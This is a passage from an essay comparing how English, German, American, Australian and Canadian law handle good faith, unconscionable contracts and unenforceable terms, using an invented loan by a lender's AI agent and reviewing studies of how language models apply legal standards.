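Löffler and colleagues had one Chilean legal expert label each contract and a second review the labels. They then discussed the labels until they agreed, so the 2025 study gives no figure for how often they had disagreed. It does describe a borderline case involving clauses that let the provider change the contract. Such a clause is dark if the provider can make changes without notice, because the statute lists it. The experts called the clause gray if the provider gives a month's notice, but they conceded that a stricter reader could still call it dark, because the customer's only real choice may still be to leave the service.

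*Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective* (2023) does report a figure. Its annotators were not judging terms under the directive, but each had more than five years' experience of carrying out contracts. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64. Kappa is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. If two annotators each call half of the sentences unfair, they would agree on 50 percent by chance, and a kappa of 0.64 means that they agree on 82 percent:

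(0.82 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

The two annotators would still disagree about nearly one sentence in five, even though their guidelines required them to treat any clear imbalance as unfair. A third annotator decided those cases. Trained lawyers might agree more often, especially about types of clause that the CJEU has already ruled on, but the disagreement in *ParkingEye* suggests that training does not settle the difficult cases.

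The labels in Braun and Matthes's *AGB-DE* (2024), a German collection of 3,764 clauses from consumer contracts, come closest to the legal question itself. Annotators had to mark a clause as potentially void if they thought a consumer living in Germany "could successfully challenge the clause in court", according to the instruction quoted in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). They were asked to predict how judges would rule, not to give their own moral view.

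The scores were much lower than on CLAUDETTE's labels. No model exceeded an F1 of 0.35 when void clauses were as rare as in the full collection, and the best model reached 0.54 on a more balanced selection. This gap would be expected if predicting a court's decision is harder than recognising a familiar clause. However, the two collections also differ in language and size, and were tested with different models, so the gap does not measure the difficulty of legal judgment exactly.

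One model in that study made a mistake unrelated to good faith. It called a clause potentially invalid because customers had to pay for returning goods, and cited section 357 of the German Civil Code. Until 2014, that section protected customers from this cost for many purchases, but it now provides the opposite.

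## English law's refusal of a general duty of good faith

English judges apply a good faith test to consumers' standard contracts because a 1993 EU directive brought one into British law, but they have refused to adopt a general duty of good faith in contract law. In 1992, Britain's highest court ruled that a duty to negotiate in good faith could not work.

### A business sold to someone else

In March 1987 Mr and Mrs Miles were selling a photographic processing business and its London premises. The brothers Martin and Charles Walford agreed in principle to pay £2 million, and later claimed the true value was about £3 million. The sale was still "subject to contract", so neither side was bound. But Mr Miles promised by telephone to stop talking to other buyers if the Walfords' bank confirmed by Friday that it would lend them the money. The bank's letter arrived in time. Ten days after that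 Friday, the Mileses announced they were selling to a company linked to their auditors, for the same £2 million.

The Walfords argued that the promise implied a duty to keep negotiating in good faith. All five judges in the House of Lords rejected this argument in *Walford and Others v Miles and Another* (1992). Lord Ackner thought such a duty too uncertain, because a seller could never know when he could walk away and a court could not police his motives. He also called it "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". A negotiator may pursue his own interest, and even walk out in the hope of a better offer, as long as he makes no misrepresentations.

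A promise to deal with nobody else for a fixed period would have been binding, but Mr Miles had not named a period. Lord Justice Bingham, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, would have treated the promise as lasting for a reasonable time and stopped the Mileses from ending that time with a "bogus impasse". Lord Ackner replied that this would indirectly impose a duty of good faith.

Mills and Loveridge, in *The Uncertain Future of Walford v. Miles*, call the reasoning faulty and point to later decisions on mediation. The argument from uncertainty does look weak, since courts regularly decide whether someone acted honestly. But even with a duty of good faith, the Walfords might not have won the £1 million they claimed. Their lawyer accepted that a seller could withdraw for an irrational reason if he honestly believed in it, and Mrs Miles testified that she and her husband feared losing staff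 and worried about his health.

The Walfords kept £700 for wasted expenses because the trial judge had found that Mr Miles's promises were misrepresentations. German law requires negotiating parties to take account of each other's interests, but a party who wrongly breaks off talks there also usually owes only the other side's wasted expenses.

### Why English judges prefer piecemeal solutions

Bingham had already given the best-known description of the English approach in *Interfoto Picture Library Ltd v Stiletto Visual Programmes Ltd*, decided in 1987 and reported in 1989. An advertising agency had borrowed 47 photographic transparencies from a picture library and returned them late. The library billed it £3,783.50 under a term in the delivery note that set a charge of £5 a day for each transparency. The Court of Appeal held that a business cannot rely on a particularly onerous term unless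 it has drawn attention to it, and awarded the library only a reasonable fee.

Bingham observed that many civil-law systems would reach such results through an overriding principle of good faith. English law instead develops solutions "in response to demonstrated problems of unfairness" (quoted in Steyn 1991). This describes how English law deals with unfairness and does not imply that judges should tolerate it. The court did not have to decide what good faith means to relieve the agency of the charge.

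The usual defence of this method starts from freedom of contract. Fenwick Elliott's *Can you imply good faith into agreements made under English law?* explains the traditional view that parties are free to pursue their own goals. Judges also worry about certainty, because a company that has negotiated a right to end a contract wants to know that it can use that right. Many foreign companies choose English law for deals with no connection to England, and lawyers often attribute this to the courts' respect for the written terms.

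The commercial argument against a general duty of good faith is weaker than it sounds, because New York law implies such a duty into the performance of every contract and international businesses often choose that law too. Companies can tolerate the duty because New York courts generally don't let it override express terms.

### Relational contracts and the Post Office

The most direct challenge came in 2013, in a dispute over Manchester United toiletries. The supplier had shipped orders late, given its distributor false information and allowed shops to undercut the agreed duty-free prices, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *High Court implies a duty of good faith*. In *Yam Seng Pte Limited v. International Trade Corporation Limited*, Leggatt (2013) found for the distributor. He held that English hostility to good faith was misplaced, and he implied a duty of good faith into the contract, with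 honesty at its core.

Leggatt derived the duty from what the parties must have intended, so they could exclude it by agreement. He thought it especially suited to "relational" contracts, long-term arrangements that depend on trust and cooperation, such as distribution agreements and franchises. Building Law Monthly's *Good faith in the performance of a contract* pointed out that the duty would cover how parties perform a contract, not how they negotiate it, so the ruling did not contradict *Walford*. JD Supra's *A new era for good faith* reports that another High Court judge followed Leggatt's ruling in 2014 in a dispute over pilots' training manuals.

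The Court of Appeal was much less receptive. Within weeks of *Yam Seng*, it repeated in a hospital catering case that English contract law has no general doctrine of good faith. In *MSC v Cottonex* (2016), Lord Justice Moore-Bick warned that parties would invoke a general principle of good faith as often to undermine their agreements as to support them. In *Candey v Bosheh* (2022), a law firm's clients settled their case on terms that left nothing for its fee. The firm accused them of bad faith, but the court refused to imply a duty of good faith.

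*Bates v Post Office* (2019) is the strongest evidence that the duty can matter. The Post Office had demanded money from subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran its branches, for shortfalls shown by its faulty Horizon accounting system, and had prosecuted hundreds of them. Mr Justice Fraser held that their contracts were relational and contained a duty of good faith. The Post Office therefore had to investigate shortfalls fairly and could not conceal known problems with the system. The Court of Appeal refused the Post Office permission to appeal.

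The subpostmasters also had an argument that did not depend on good faith. One of the standard contracts made them liable only for losses they caused by negligence, carelessness or error, so a court could have rejected many demands by reading the contract properly. Fraser also held that the duty of good faith cannot arise if an express term rules it out, so a company that writes the contract for thousands of weaker partners can exclude it.

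Campbell argues in *Good Faith and the Ubiquity of the 'Relational' Contract* that English law already has a doctrine of good faith, made up of many specific duties. He prefers these to a general principle, which he thinks invites judges to impose standards the parties never chose.

### A lawful threat

Duress, one of those specific doctrines, lets a person escape a contract made under illegitimate pressure, usually a threat to do something unlawful. In *Times Travel v Pakistan International Airlines* (2021), the UK Supreme Court had to decide when a threat to do something lawful is enough.

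Times Travel was a small family firm in Birmingham that earned almost all its income from selling the airline's tickets. Other agents were suing the airline for unpaid commission. In 2012 the airline gave lawful notice to end its agents' contracts and cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60. It then offered the firm a new contract on condition that it give up its claims to past commission. The firm signed because it would otherwise have gone out of business.

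The trial judge found duress, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the waiver was binding. It accepted that lawful pressure can amount to duress, though only rarely. Lord Hodge, for the majority, held that the conduct must be morally reprehensible and identified two situations in which courts had already found this kind of duress. In one, a person exploits knowledge of a crime to extract a benefit. In the other, a person facing a legal claim uses illegitimate means to make the claimant vulnerable, then forces them to drop the claim. The airline genuinely believed that it did not owe the commission, and its hard bargaining fitted neither description.

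Lord Hodge relied partly on the fact that English law has no general principle of good faith. An AI agent that refused only illegal acts could have planned the ticket cut and drafted the waiver. But a legal rule that set a moral standard might not have saved the firm. The Australian landlords who demanded a similar waiver from their tenants won in 2003 despite a statutory ban on unconscionable conduct.

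### A commission worth 55 percent of the credit charge

Borrowers have much broader protection. Since 2007, section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 has let a court intervene if the relationship between a lender and an individual borrower is unfair to the borrower. The court can consider the terms, how the lender used its rights, and anything else the lender did or failed to do. Once the borrower alleges unfairness, the lender must disprove it. The section is in effect a general clause, although it covers only credit.

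English law's refusal of a general duty of good faith faced its biggest test in the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025), which combined three disputes about car finance. In each, a dealer sold a car, arranged the buyer's loan and received a commission from the lender. The buyers had been told nothing about the commission, or only that there might be one. They argued that the dealers were fiduciaries, people who owe someone single-minded loyalty and may not profit secretly from their position. They said this made the commissions bribes, so the lenders had to pay the buyers the same amount.

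The Court of Appeal had agreed with the buyers, but the Supreme Court did not. Everyone could see that a dealer was trying to sell a car at a profit. Even a dealer who offers to find the best loan does not promise to put its own interests aside, and buyers who trust it to find a good deal are not relying on it to be selflessly loyal. The strict law on secret commissions therefore did not apply to these sales.

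One buyer, Marcus Johnson, still won under section 140A. Irwin Mitchell's *Supreme Court Clarifies Secret Commission Claims and Unfair Relationships in Car Finance* (2025) gives the figures. The commission was £1,650.95 and the total charge for credit was £3,023.20:

£1,650.95 ÷ £3,023.20 = 55 percent

The commission also equalled a quarter of the amount Johnson borrowed. The documents suggested that the dealer chose from a panel of lenders to meet his needs, but FirstRand had the right of first refusal. Johnson had not read the documents, which counted against him, but the judges doubted that a lender could expect an unsophisticated customer to read them. They ordered FirstRand to pay him the commission with interest.

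The other buyers received nothing, because by then only Johnson still had a claim under the Act. He lost on bribery and fiduciary duty but won on unfairness, which is unusually clear evidence that an open standard can cover conduct that narrower law does not.

### From one buyer to 12.1 million agreements

The UK Supreme Court stressed that unfairness depends heavily on the facts and that failing to disclose a commission is not always enough to establish it. But millions of drivers had bought cars in much the same way. On 30 March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, published a compensation scheme for agreements made between April 2007 and November 2024.

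The scheme replaces the open test with a short list. A lender must presume unfairness if it did not adequately disclose a high commission, a commercial tie with the dealer, or an arrangement that let the dealer adjust the interest rate to earn more. According to Grant Thornton's *FCA motor finance redress scheme*, a commission is high if it makes up at least 39 percent of the total cost of credit and at least 10 percent of the loan. The commission on Johnson's loan was well above both limits. A buyer whose lender paid a secret commission of 38 percent of the cost of credit gets nothing under the scheme unless one of the other two features is present.

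The FCA expected owners of about three quarters of the 12.1 million eligible agreements to take part, with an average payment of £829:

12.1 million × 0.75 × £829 ≈ £7.5 billion

Administration would bring the lenders' total cost to £9.1 billion. The finance arms of Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz and the lender Crédit Agricole Auto Finance have challenged the scheme in the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court. According to the law firm CMS, one of their complaints is that the rules make lenders assume an unfair relationship where this is inappropriate. The group Consumer Voice has also challenged the scheme, arguing that it compensates drivers too little.

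The lenders have a point, because a fixed list can't reproduce a test that weighs all the facts. But the alternative is to handle millions of complaints one by one. The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) estimated that this would cost firms £6 billion more. People who never complained might also get nothing. Some drivers have turned to the courts instead. In *Drivers "eye litigation" with FCA motor finance case set for February* (Rose, 2026), Kevin Durkin, a solicitor whose firm brings such claims, said his clients had received £1,800 on average. Durkin has an interest in attracting clients, and the figure may reflect stronger cases.

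The tribunal suspended parts of the scheme in July 2026, and lenders have not had to calculate or pay compensation under it since. The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027. In November the FCA found that it had misclassified some loans in its data, though Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026) puts the expected effect at under £10 per payment on average. Lenders may make early offers that match the scheme, but customers who accept give up any further claim (Wraight, *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme, with acceptance final*, 2026).

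### Would a general duty reach more?

Canada is a good comparison because its contract law, outside Quebec, grew out of English law. In *Bhasin v Hrynew* (2014), a company that sold education savings plans misled one of its dealers, Harish Bhasin, about a reorganisation that would have put him under a rival. It then declined to renew his contract, as the contract allowed. The Supreme Court of Canada recognised good faith as an organising principle of contract law and derived from it a new duty of honest performance, which forbids parties to lie or knowingly mislead each other about matters directly linked to performing the contract. Bhasin received C$87,000 for the lost value of his business.

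The Canadian duty of honesty applies to every contract, and parties cannot exclude it altogether. An English claimant in Bhasin's position would have to persuade a judge that the contract was relational, or find another ground such as misrepresentation. But the Canadian duty does not require anyone to volunteer information or give up an advantage. It would not have helped the Walfords, who were still negotiating, or Times Travel, which the airline had pressured but not deceived. A duty of honesty is more predictable than a general duty of good faith because it covers much less.

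English law protects consumers from much of the same harm as systems with a general clause do. It does so through section 140A, the rules on unfair terms and, since 2023, an FCA requirement that financial firms act in good faith towards retail customers, though customers cannot sue over a breach of the FCA requirement. English courts would probably also have freed the German daughter who guaranteed her father's debts. Since *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), a bank that takes a guarantee from a debtor's relative has had to make sure that the relative understands the risk, normally through a solicitor. If a solicitor had advised the daughter properly, the guarantee would usually have stood even though she could never pay it, whereas German courts would still presume it immoral.

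Businesses are less well protected. Section 140A does not cover loans to companies, and the rules on unfair consumer terms did not apply to Times Travel's contract. An Australian travel agency in the same position could now sue under section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law and ask a judge to consider the airline's bargaining power and tactics. The agency might still lose, but the airline could not win merely by showing that each of its steps was lawful.

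## One loan tested under each law: void deals, damages and forbidden conduct

A travel agency that lost in England might have won in Australia, but real disputes make laws hard to compare because the facts differ too. This section therefore applies each law to the same invented loan. A lender's AI agent lends a consumer 10,000 for one year at 21 percent, when comparable loans cost 10 percent. The agent states the rate clearly, but it knows that the borrower is behind on other debts and wrongly believes that paying late costs nothing. The small print contains a default fee far above what a late payment costs the lender.

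Germany's new provision on consumer loans gives the clearest answer. With a market rate of 10 percent, its two thresholds are 20 percent (the relative one) and 22 percent (the absolute one), and this loan passes only the first:

(21 − 10) ÷ 10 = 110 percent above the market rate

21 − 10 = 11 percentage points above it

Either threshold is enough, so the loan is void. The other laws require more judgment, and the results below are predictions.

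| Law | Test met? | Consequence | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: consumer loans, section 492(9) | Yes, as a rule | Loan void, no interest due | Borrower |
| Germany: immoral harm, section 826 | Doubtful | Damages that undo the loan | Borrower |
| US: unconscionability | Rate doubtful, fee more likely | Court refuses to enforce all or part | Borrower, usually in defence |
| US: unfairness, section 5(n) | Rate no, fee possibly | Order to stop, sometimes refunds | FTC |
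| US: abusive practices | Probably | Penalties and refunds | CFPB and states |
| Australia: unconscionable conduct | Probably | Penalties, compensation, altered contract | Regulator or borrower |
| Australia: unfair terms | Rate exempt, fee probably | Fee void, plus penalties | Regulator, or borrower without penalties |
| EU: unfair practices | Rate no, fee possibly | Orders, fines, remedies for the consumer | Authorities, consumer groups or borrower |
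| EU: unfair terms | Rate exempt, fee probably | Fee not binding | Borrower or consumer groups |
| England: unfair credit relationship | Probably | Court can cut the debt | Borrower |

The amount the borrower owes depends on which law applies. In Germany they would normally repay 10,000 without interest. An American judge who followed *Frostifresh* might allow a reasonable finance charge, perhaps at the market rate, for a total of 11,000. Under the EU directive on unfair terms, the borrower does not have to pay the default fee but still owes 12,100.

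The American result is the hardest to predict. In *Unconscionability's Greatly Exaggerated Death*, Russell reports that judges across the country have recently voided or rewritten payday loans, mortgages and other credit because the interest rate or another core term was unconscionable. But payday loans often cost several hundred percent a year, so those rulings are little help in predicting how a judge would treat a loan at 21 percent.

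Small changes to the loan show which facts matter under each law. If the agent cut the rate to 19.9 percent, the German presumption would no longer apply, but little else in the table would change. If it kept the rate at 21 percent but corrected the borrower's mistake and charged a modest fee, the loan would probably be safe nearly everywhere except Germany.

Several of these predictions also depend on whether a court treats the agent's knowledge as the lender's. Section 826 is the hardest case, because it requires intent by someone at the top of the company, and people there may never have heard of this loan. O'Keefe and colleagues list the mental states of AI agents among the open questions for their proposal, and suspect that negligence may sometimes be harder to establish than intent.

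### Why a void contract is not an offence

Under section 492(9), American unconscionability and the English credit law, the lender at worst loses what it bargained for. In *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained how this differs from a penalty. Criminal law imposes duties on people whether they want them or not. The law of contracts and wills gives people powers, such as the power to leave a house to a friend, and sets conditions for using them. A will that needs two witnesses and has only one is void, but the person who wrote it has not breached any duty.

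Hart thought it was a mistake to treat nullity as a mild punishment. Legislators punish assault because they want less of it, but they don't object to informal promises and merely decline to enforce them. A ban on assault would also still make sense without the punishment, whereas the two-witness rule would make no sense without nullity, just as football would have no scoring rule if shots that missed the goal also counted.

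Moral clauses fit this account less well than wills do. Kramer argues in *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences* that Hart overstated his first point. The law invalidates contracts with people who are too young or not of sound mind partly to deter others from exploiting them, and the nullity often works like a sanction. It works in much the same way against a German lender who loses even the interest it could lawfully have charged. Section 138 also fits Hart's second point poorly, because "do not exploit people in distress" would still be an intelligible standard if courts stopped voiding immoral contracts.

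So a usurious loan is closer to an offence than an unwitnessed will is. But section 138 itself imposes no duty on the lender, and an AI agent looking for prohibitions would find none there.

A second distinction is between rules for the public and rules for officials. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, the law professor Dan-Cohen (1984) calls the first kind conduct rules and the second decision rules. He takes an example from Jeremy Bentham, in which "Let no man steal" is a conduct rule and an instruction to judges to hang convicted thieves is a decision rule. He then imagines that the public and the officials live in two soundproof rooms, so lawmakers must send each group its own messages. To classify a real rule, he asks which room lawmakers would have sent it to, given the policies behind it.

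Dan-Cohen limits his claims to criminal law, but the test is useful for contracts too. Section 2-302 of the American commercial code lets a court refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, so it is worded as a decision rule. Section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law is worded as a conduct rule, because it forbids businesses to act unconscionably. But the wording does not settle which kind of rule a section is, since lawmakers who adopted section 2-302 to prevent oppression would presumably want sellers as well as courts to hear about it.

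In reality, sellers know the decision rules that judges apply. A cautious seller may therefore avoid unconscionable terms even if no rule forbids them, while a less scrupulous one learns that a judge will at worst take away the excess profit.

### Reasons to stop at refusing enforcement

Legislators have some good reasons for this restraint. Germany's Constitutional Court observed in the case of the daughter's guarantee that enforcing a contract requires the state's help. Courts can withhold that help without anyone policing every bargain. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Exploitation, Social Justice* quotes the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who argues that people may refuse to be complicit in someone else's immoral project. A judge who turns away an exploitative lender is therefore not necessarily treating the borrower like a child. Shiffrin concedes that this does not fully justify the refusal,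 because respecting people's autonomy can mean helping them do things one disagrees with.

Non-enforcement is also easier to defend than a fine or a prison sentence when the standard is vague, because a lender who misjudges what good morals require loses only the deal. Some of Kobelt's customers preferred his credit to none, and non-enforcement lets people in that position carry on with a doubtful bargain if nobody takes it to court.

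These laws work only if people who object to a bad term know they can challenge it. Someone who obeys a void term because they think it is binding does not benefit from a judge's refusal to enforce such terms.

### Void terms that people obey

The invented loan shows why a lender might take the risk. Suppose that the lender collects 2,100 in interest from every borrower who pays and nothing from those who challenge the loan. A safer loan at 19.9 percent would bring in 1,990 from everyone. Leaving aside legal costs, the void loan earns more as long as fewer than about 5 percent of borrowers challenge it:

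(2,100 − 1,990) ÷ 2,100 = 5.2 percent

Compared with a loan at the market rate, it earns more until over half of them do.

*On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2017) examines how often landlords use terms that courts would not enforce. Furth-Matzkin collected 70 residential leases in the Boston area from landlords, agents and tenants, and compared them with Massachusetts law. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, 51 leases (73 percent) contained at least one unenforceable clause, 65 (93 percent) at least one misleading clause, and 47 (67 percent) both. Many of these clauses concerned repairs. Massachusetts law makes the landlord responsible for necessary repairs and lets tenants who do the work themselves deduct the cost from their rent. Some leases said that the tenant was responsible and that the landlord could charge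 the tenant for repairs.

She also surveyed 279 Massachusetts tenants online. Over 90 percent had looked at their lease to learn their rights and responsibilities, and almost half of that group had consulted nothing else. Only 3 percent had threatened legal action.

Seventy leases, many of them from students, are a small and unrepresentative sample. *Leases as Forms* (Hoffman and Strezhnev, 2022) uses about 170,000 leases that landlords filed in Philadelphia eviction cases between 2005 and 2019. That sample is also biased, since most tenancies do not end in an eviction case. *Deterring Unenforceable Terms* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reports that more than half of the leases not covered by subsidised-housing rules contained an unenforceable term, and that such terms became more common over time. They were also more likely in leases for expensive homes in richer, whiter areas, so the problem is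 not limited to slum landlords. Part of the explanation is that landlords increasingly use the same few printed forms.

Void terms change what people believe about the law. In *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019), participants read a lease and decided whether the landlord was liable for damage to a tenant's property. They could search the web and earned money for a correct answer. Of those whose lease contained a void disclaimer, 32 percent thought the landlord was liable, compared with 72 percent when the lease did not mention liability and 89 percent when it stated the law correctly.

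The same thing happens outside experiments. Wilf-Townsend describes surveys of American workers whose contracts forbid them from joining a competitor. Such clauses are about as common in California, where they are essentially banned, as in Florida, where courts often enforce them. About 40 percent of workers with such a clause said it was a factor in turning down a competitor's offer, and the share was roughly the same whether or not their state enforced the clauses. Employers may not care much about enforcement either. Washington State made these clauses void for anyone earning under $100,000, but employers did not raise salaries that were just below that line to keep the clauses valid.

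Some drafters clearly know that a clause is invalid and use it anyway. One law firm sent clients a model liability waiver for children with a note that such waivers "are simply of no validity" but might discourage some parents from suing. Other businesses kept using a waiver after a court had struck down the same text. Many more probably copy an old form or use one contract for every state. An AI agent would have less excuse, because it can check each clause against local law for very little money.

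### Laws that forbid the offer itself

German law once used the "good morals" standard to stop conduct, as well as to void contracts and award damages. Section 1 of the 1909 competition act let competitors and trade associations sue a business that competed by immoral means, and a court could order it to stop before any customer had lost money. Consumer associations gained the same right in 1965. In principle, a lender that attracted customers with immoral loans could have faced such an order even if no borrower complained.

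Parliament replaced "good morals" with "unfair" in 2004 but kept the prohibition. The government explained that the old standard seemed antiquated and needlessly branded competitors as immoral. The Benetton case also supports restraint, because a clause that only voids contracts would not have allowed judges to ban an advertisement.

Australia moved more recently from voiding unfair terms to forbidding them. Until November 2023, a court could declare an unfair term in a standard contract void, but the business paid no penalty for having used it. The government concluded that this did not deter businesses enough. Since 9 November 2023, a business that proposes an unfair term in a standard contract with a consumer or small business breaks the law when the contract is made, and again if it later relies on the term. Each unfair term is a separate breach. Matching rules cover loans, so the lender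 in the example could owe a penalty for the default fee even if this borrower always paid on time.

American law has such bans only for particular terms. The federal law on electronic payments bans terms in consumer contracts that waive the rights it grants, and California bans clauses that stop customers from criticising a business. Wilf-Townsend proposes a general penalty for companies that put clearly unenforceable terms into mass contracts. The company already has a lawyer and needs to check a clause only once, while each customer would have to learn the law separately. Limiting the penalty to clear cases addresses much of the worry about vagueness but would leave out most disputes over what is unconscionable.

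### What an agent that avoids only illegal acts would do

The working test for law-following AI is whether a human who made this loan would break the law. In Australia, the agent should probably refuse to make it. In Germany, usury is a crime, and lending at more than twice the market rate to someone whose debts leave them little choice may qualify, so the agent should at least hesitate. If the borrower were well off and merely careless, the loan would still be void, but it would not be criminal usury because the lender would not be exploiting anyone's distress. The agent could then make the loan unless the offer was also an unfair commercial practice.

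Better legal predictions would not change this. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent act on its prediction of how a court would rule. The agent could correctly predict that a court would void the loan and still find no duty to refuse it. A ban on deception would help in some cases, since a void clause misleads the customer about their rights. But some American courts presume that everyone knows the law, and so hold that no one can be deceived by a false statement about it. A Georgia court repeated this rule in 2018.

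Human lawyers are not much more constrained. According to Wilf-Townsend, a committee of the California bar drafted an opinion that would have barred lawyers from recommending contract terms they know to be illegal. The draft expressly did not cover terms that are merely unenforceable, and the committee still dropped it.

A developer could tell the agent never to offer terms that are void because they are exploitative or unfair. Ruling out every term that a court would refuse to enforce would be too broad, because courts also refuse to enforce many harmless arrangements, like Hart's informal promises. The narrower instruction fits Boeglin's view that law should be a coach for AI as well as an umpire. Offering the German loan is not forbidden, so an umpire would have nothing to penalize, but a coach could use section 138 as an example of how not to treat a customer.

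Arguably, this holds AI agents to a stricter standard than the legislature chose for people, but some of the reasons for restraint matter less for an AI agent. Refusing to draft a contract does not punish anyone, and if the agent misjudges a borderline term, the lender can ask a human to review it. The concern for people who would rather have a bad loan than none applies just as strongly to an AI agent. An agent that could only refuse would be little help to a borrower in arrears, so it should also look for a cheaper loan, or offer the same one without the hidden fee and with a clear explanation of what paying late would cost.

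## What moral standards cost in predictability, and how well AI applies them

An AI agent that must never offer exploitative terms has to work out which terms are exploitative. A human lender, the lender's lawyer and eventually a judge would have to do the same, and their time costs money. Kaplow's 1992 article explains when it is better for lawmakers to settle such a question once, in advance, by writing a rule.

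### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow compares what rules and standards cost to write, learn and apply. A rule costs more to write, because someone must investigate the issue and decide the answer in advance. A standard costs more to follow and enforce, because people must predict what a court will decide, and the court must then decide it. The choice between them depends largely on how often the conduct occurs.

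Suppose that a rule on credit charges costs 1 million to write and nothing to apply. A standard costs nothing to write, but 50 per loan in advice and court time. The two cost the same at:

1,000,000 ÷ 50 = 20,000 loans

Above that number, a rule is cheaper than a standard. German banks make far more consumer loans than that, so a fixed threshold for interest rates makes sense. Schemes that buy people's cars and rent them back are rare, so a standard is cheaper for them.

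People also don't always pay for advice. Someone who would have to spend 50 to avoid a mistake that would cost them 20 will guess. A rule they can look up may therefore lead to better behaviour than a standard, even if a judge applying the standard would reach a fairer result afterwards.

Kaplow thinks that critics who say rules catch harmless acts and miss harmful ones are often comparing a simple rule with a complex standard. Lawmakers can make a rule as detailed as they are willing to pay for, but they can only include details they foresee.

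AI changes several of these figures. If a language model can assess a loan for 0.05, and court costs fall in proportion, the rule becomes cheaper than the standard only after 20 million loans. Nearly free advice therefore favours standards. But AI agents may also make many more loans, and AI can help to write rules. If a rule costs 10,000 to write, it becomes cheaper after 200,000 loans. So it is unclear whether rules or standards will benefit more from AI.

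The price of advice also matters less if the advice is wrong. A model that misjudges one loan in a hundred makes 200,000 mistakes in 20 million loans. Human lenders also make mistakes, but these vary from lender to lender, while copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistake. Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that legal doctrine could become "increasingly centralized and brittle" as AI agents take on more legal roles. But a developer can correct every copy after a single court ruling, while news of a ruling may take years to reach every shopkeeper.

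### How much warning the law has to give

A business that breaks a vague standard may complain that nobody told it what the standard required. American courts have considered this objection in two cases about the FTC's power over unfair practices.

Hackers broke into the computers of the hotel group Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they stole the payment details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that the company had stored card details in readable text and used passwords that were easy to guess. Wyndham replied that no rule had specified what security it needed.

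In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeal court rejected this defence. It held that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct *could* fall within the statute. The company could itself have compared the costs and benefits of better security, and after the second attack it should have realised that a court might find its security inadequate.

The FTC lost *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) in another appeal court. An employee of a medical laboratory had installed file-sharing software, which exposed data on about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The court assumed that careless security could be unfair, but struck down the order because it did not tell the laboratory to do or stop doing anything specific. If two experts later disagreed about what was reasonable, a judge could not fairly punish the laboratory for breaching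 the order.

The decisions are compatible because a general statute can be vaguer than an order to one company. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, which makes the vagueness easier to accept. Australian law is harsher, with penalties of up to A$100 million for "unconscionable" conduct.

Easily available legal predictions weaken the complaint that moral standards give too little notice. If a company's AI agent estimates a 40 percent chance that a sales practice is unlawful, the company can hardly say that it had no warning. But a developer who tells the agent only to "act reasonably" has the same problem as the FTC in *LabMD*, because testers may disagree about whether the agent complied.

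### A model that ignored sympathy

The first experiments to test the quality of these predictions compared AI with real judges. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The experiment varied whether a weak precedent supported the defendant and whether he seemed likeable. The defendant's character swayed the judges more than the precedent did, although law professors had predicted the opposite.

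In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken. GPT-4o responded strongly to the precedent but not to sympathy, the opposite of the original result.

A second experiment compared rules with standards. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case in which they had to choose which state's law applied. Some had to use a rule, the law of the place where the accident happened, and others a standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The study found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. In a legal blog summary with the same title, Spamann and Klerman (2023) add that judges who were supposed to apply the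 standard tended to decide according to the old rule.

Posner and Saran repeated this experiment too, in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave that April, the AI models applied the law consistently and without mistakes, while the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

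These are good results for law-following AI, but they show little about how well AI applies moral standards. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant in the war crimes case, so a judge who followed the law should have ignored it. In a case about an unconscionable contract, the buyer's poverty and poor English are part of the legal test, so a model that follows the law should consider them. Neither experiment tested whether a model would do so.

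Posner is not convinced that strict application is a virtue. He points out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and few people would want them as judges. He suspects that AI models learn the "official story" of law from published judgments, without the experience and social pressures that influence real decisions. When a case could go either way, he wants a human to decide it so that people can argue about the decision.

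### When the same question gets two answers

Other researchers found that models are much less consistent. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi asked language models five legal questions, each in 2,000 different wordings, and the answers varied with the wording. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win in 500 hard questions from real cases, using the same wording each time. The models sometimes favoured one side and sometimes the other, even on the setting that makes their answers least random.

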